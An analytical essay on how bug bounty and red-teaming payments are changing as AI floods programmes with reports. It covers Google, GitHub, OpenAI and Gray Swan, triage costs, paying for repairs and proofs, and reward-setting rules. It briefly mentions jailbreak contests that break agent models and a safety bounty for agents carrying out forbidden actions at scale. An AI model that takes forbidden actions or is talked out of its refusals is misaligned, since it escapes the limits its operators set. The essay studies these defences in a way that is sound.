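Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026, after a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority" of which were invalid. The bounty programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 since 2022 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about threats to the software's supply chain. Volunteer maintainers and Google's engineers had both been struggling with the reports (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has promised an update in early 2027, and meanwhile directs people to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements.

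The pause ended the work of triaging reports, but it also removed the reward for any valid ones. GitHub kept its public bounty and added a permanent private one with higher rewards and faster replies. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) lists the new rates, which took effect on 27 July.

| Severity | Public programme | Private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
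| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public rates are at most half of what GitHub paid before. Critical flaws used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To join the private programme, a tester must have found one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws.

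This gives newcomers a reason to stay, but it may also encourage them to delay reporting their most serious findings. A tester might need one more low-severity finding to qualify, and have found both that and a critical flaw. If private rates apply only to reports she files after joining, she earns $11,000 by reporting the critical flaw first and $30,250 by reporting it second, so she has a reason to leave the more dangerous flaw open longer. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the private rate for the report that qualifies her.

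OpenAI has instead raised its rewards. Its top bounty went from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November 2026 the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Well-documented reports earn a multiple of the basic bounty, regular contributors get loyalty bonuses, and short campaigns offer extra money for testing new features.

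A quality multiplier encourages better reports but does not stop people from sending bad ones. Unlike the software firm, OpenAI can probably afford a great deal of triage. If testers respond as Google's did in 2024, the higher rates will bring in more of the best reports without greatly increasing the total.

OpenAI pays much less for the failures red teamers look for than for conventional security flaws. Its separate safety bounty, which covers problems such as an AI agent carrying out forbidden actions on a large scale, pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The maximum for a conventional security flaw was then $100,000. One possible reason is that engineers can fix a software bug permanently, but a model trained to refuse a harmful request may still comply when the request is rephrased.

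Gray Swan is short of testers skilled enough to attack AI agents. In its first contest, in September 2024, participants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but usually less than a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn reports that developers have since made their models much more resistant. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 members, but the company's chief executive says it would be shrinking if the company didn't work hard to keep them interested.

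The $300,000 prize fund of October 2026 is about 75% larger than the one in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. If a successful attack now takes more than 75% longer to find, and all else is equal, participants earn less per hour than before. Beginner challenges may increase the supply of testers more than a bigger prize would, since prizes mostly attract people who already have the skills.

### Paying for repairs and proofs

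Finding flaws has become so cheap that repair is often the bottleneck. Sprague (2026) reports in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that HackerOne's customers cut the time they took to fix critical flaws by about 70% in a year, yet their backlog of unresolved ones grew. Most of the delay now comes before the repair, when engineers must confirm that a flaw is real, judge how much it matters, and decide who should fix it.

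A buyer can pay for a tested repair instead of a description of the problem. The buyer can test the repair by running the attack before and after it and checking that everything else still works. Engineers still have to review the change, because it may hide the symptom, break something that the tests don't cover or contain a new flaw that its author added on purpose. Paying for repairs has the same weakness as paying for data cleaning, since an employee could plant a flaw and share the reward with an outsider who "finds" it. Ozment suggests catching such employees by having security staff pose as outside testers and offer employees this kind of deal.

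A repair that removes a whole class of flaws can be worth far more than one that removes a single flaw. In the earlier example, removing one of 100 flaws was worth $160 and removing them all was worth $497,000. Buyers can also pay for the tools that find such classes. In Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris recalls that when a hacker turned up with a batch of flaws, Microsoft's security team suspected a new tool and offered to pay for it, because Microsoft wanted to learn from it and improve its own testing.

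A mathematical proof can go further and show that a program never fails in a given way, for any input within the limits the proof covers. Writing one has traditionally taken years of expert work. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took about 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could greatly reduce that work.

Proofs are unusually easy to buy because a program can check each submission. The buyer specifies the property it wants proved and posts a price. Rejecting invalid proofs takes almost no work, so the buyer can let anyone take part without a deposit, including people who rely entirely on AI. Choosing the property takes most of the skill. A seller would choose one that is easy to prove but useless, so the buyer should pay a separate expert to write it.

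For the X-ray product, a proof could show that the software never attaches one patient's result to another patient's record. It couldn't show that the model recognises pneumonia, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what pneumonia looks like on a scan. That part of the work still needs correctly labelled scans and people to look for failures.

### Paying for speed

A flaw costs its owner more the longer it stays open. If the software firm faces a 0.4% chance each day of an attack that would cost $500,000, each day of delay costs it $2,000 on average. A demonstration that helps engineers finish two days sooner is worth $4,000, which would justify a 40% bonus on a $10,000 bounty. Hiring another engineer to clear the backlog might save more. If the firm runs the model on its own computers, it can fix the product for every clinic at once, but a company whose customers install its software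 themselves has to wait for each one to update.

Ozment proposed withholding part of a tester's reward if somebody exploits the flaw she reported before a fix is ready. This discourages her from also selling the flaw to criminals if they would pay less than she stands to lose. The penalty is harder to justify when AI tools can lead several people to the same flaw, because she may lose money over a leak or an attack she had nothing to do with.

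Some companies try to shorten the delay by automating the whole process. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes AI agents that continuously look for flaws, confirm them and prepare repairs for review. OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary lead because they can give agents access to their own code and use stronger models than the open-weight ones available to everyone. As that lead shrinks, yearly tests become a worse substitute for continuous testing.

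### Whether human testers are still needed

Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argues that AI makes human testers more valuable, though her business depends on companies continuing to pay them. Her main evidence is that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. That shows strong demand for bounties, but some of the growth may come from testers who use AI to find more flaws. Sprague herself says that easy findings now pay less.

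Sprague's argument about blind spots is stronger. If an AI model finds 90 of 100 flaws but misses the same ten every time, running it again adds nothing. A person who finds only one flaw in five, independently of the model, will find about two of those ten. But a different AI model might find them too, and Sprague accepts that an independent check can come from "a different model, a different method or a different mind". Her argument therefore supports using a variety of checks, which can include people but doesn't have to.

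Developers are still buying human red teaming. Reflection AI paid for 1,000 hours of it from Handshake and 500 from Mercor, in addition to Gray Swan's automated tests. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's own models to attack its systems.

Human testers are also helping to automate their own work. Gray Swan trained Shade, its automated attacker, partly on techniques from its public contests, so an attack that earned its inventor a few dollars may be useful in thousands of later tests. Contests that pay the same for every success undervalue such a technique. They could simply make a larger one-off payment for techniques that Shade hadn't already tried, whereas a royalty each time a technique works would be hard to calculate.

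The software firm can measure what outside testers add by first running several AI testing tools, fixing the flaws they find, and paying outsiders only for flaws the tools missed. If outsiders keep finding serious flaws, they are worth paying, whether or not they use AI.

### When to raise, lower or redirect pay

A bounty has to be high enough for testers and low enough for the buyer. Let c be the cost of a search, q the chance that it earns the reward, and V the value to the buyer of removing the flaw. The reward should then satisfy

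c/q ≤ B ≤ V − t/s,

where t/s is again the triage cost per valid report. In the earlier examples, a search costs $1,000 and earns the reward one time in five, so testers need at least $5,000. If removing the flaw is worth $22,600 and only 2% of reports are valid, the firm can pay up to $15,100. If removing it is worth $2,500, no bounty will work, and the firm should put the money into repairs or stop looking for that kind of flaw.

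The firm will never know these numbers exactly, but it can watch for signs that they have changed. It could review them every three months and whenever a much stronger AI model becomes available.

| What the firm observes | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Its own attack tools find serious flaws more cheaply | Repair those flaws, then raise rewards for serious ones that the tools miss |
| No valid reports arrive, and nobody finds a planted flaw | Raise the reward or hire testers by the hour, since few people are probably looking |
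| No valid reports arrive, but testers quickly find planted flaws | Stop raising the reward, and offer bonuses for testing new features |
| The share of valid reports falls | Keep the bounty, but require a working demonstration or a small deposit |
| Confirmed flaws wait longer for repair | Move money from minor bounties to triage and repair |
| Many reports have the same cause | Pay for one repair or proof that covers them all |
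| Its own tools already find most of what outsiders report | Lower or end the reward for that type of flaw |

Bounty programs should announce cuts in rewards ahead of time but apply raises immediately. Notice of a cut encourages testers to report what they have before it takes effect, and GitHub honoured its old rates for every report filed before the deadline. Because notice of a raise encourages testers to wait, OpenAI's approach was better suited to one. Its new rates took effect when it announced them, and it applied them to reports it had not yet paid for and paid the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. If testers expect the same treatment next time, they have less reason to hold back a flaw in the hope of a higher reward.
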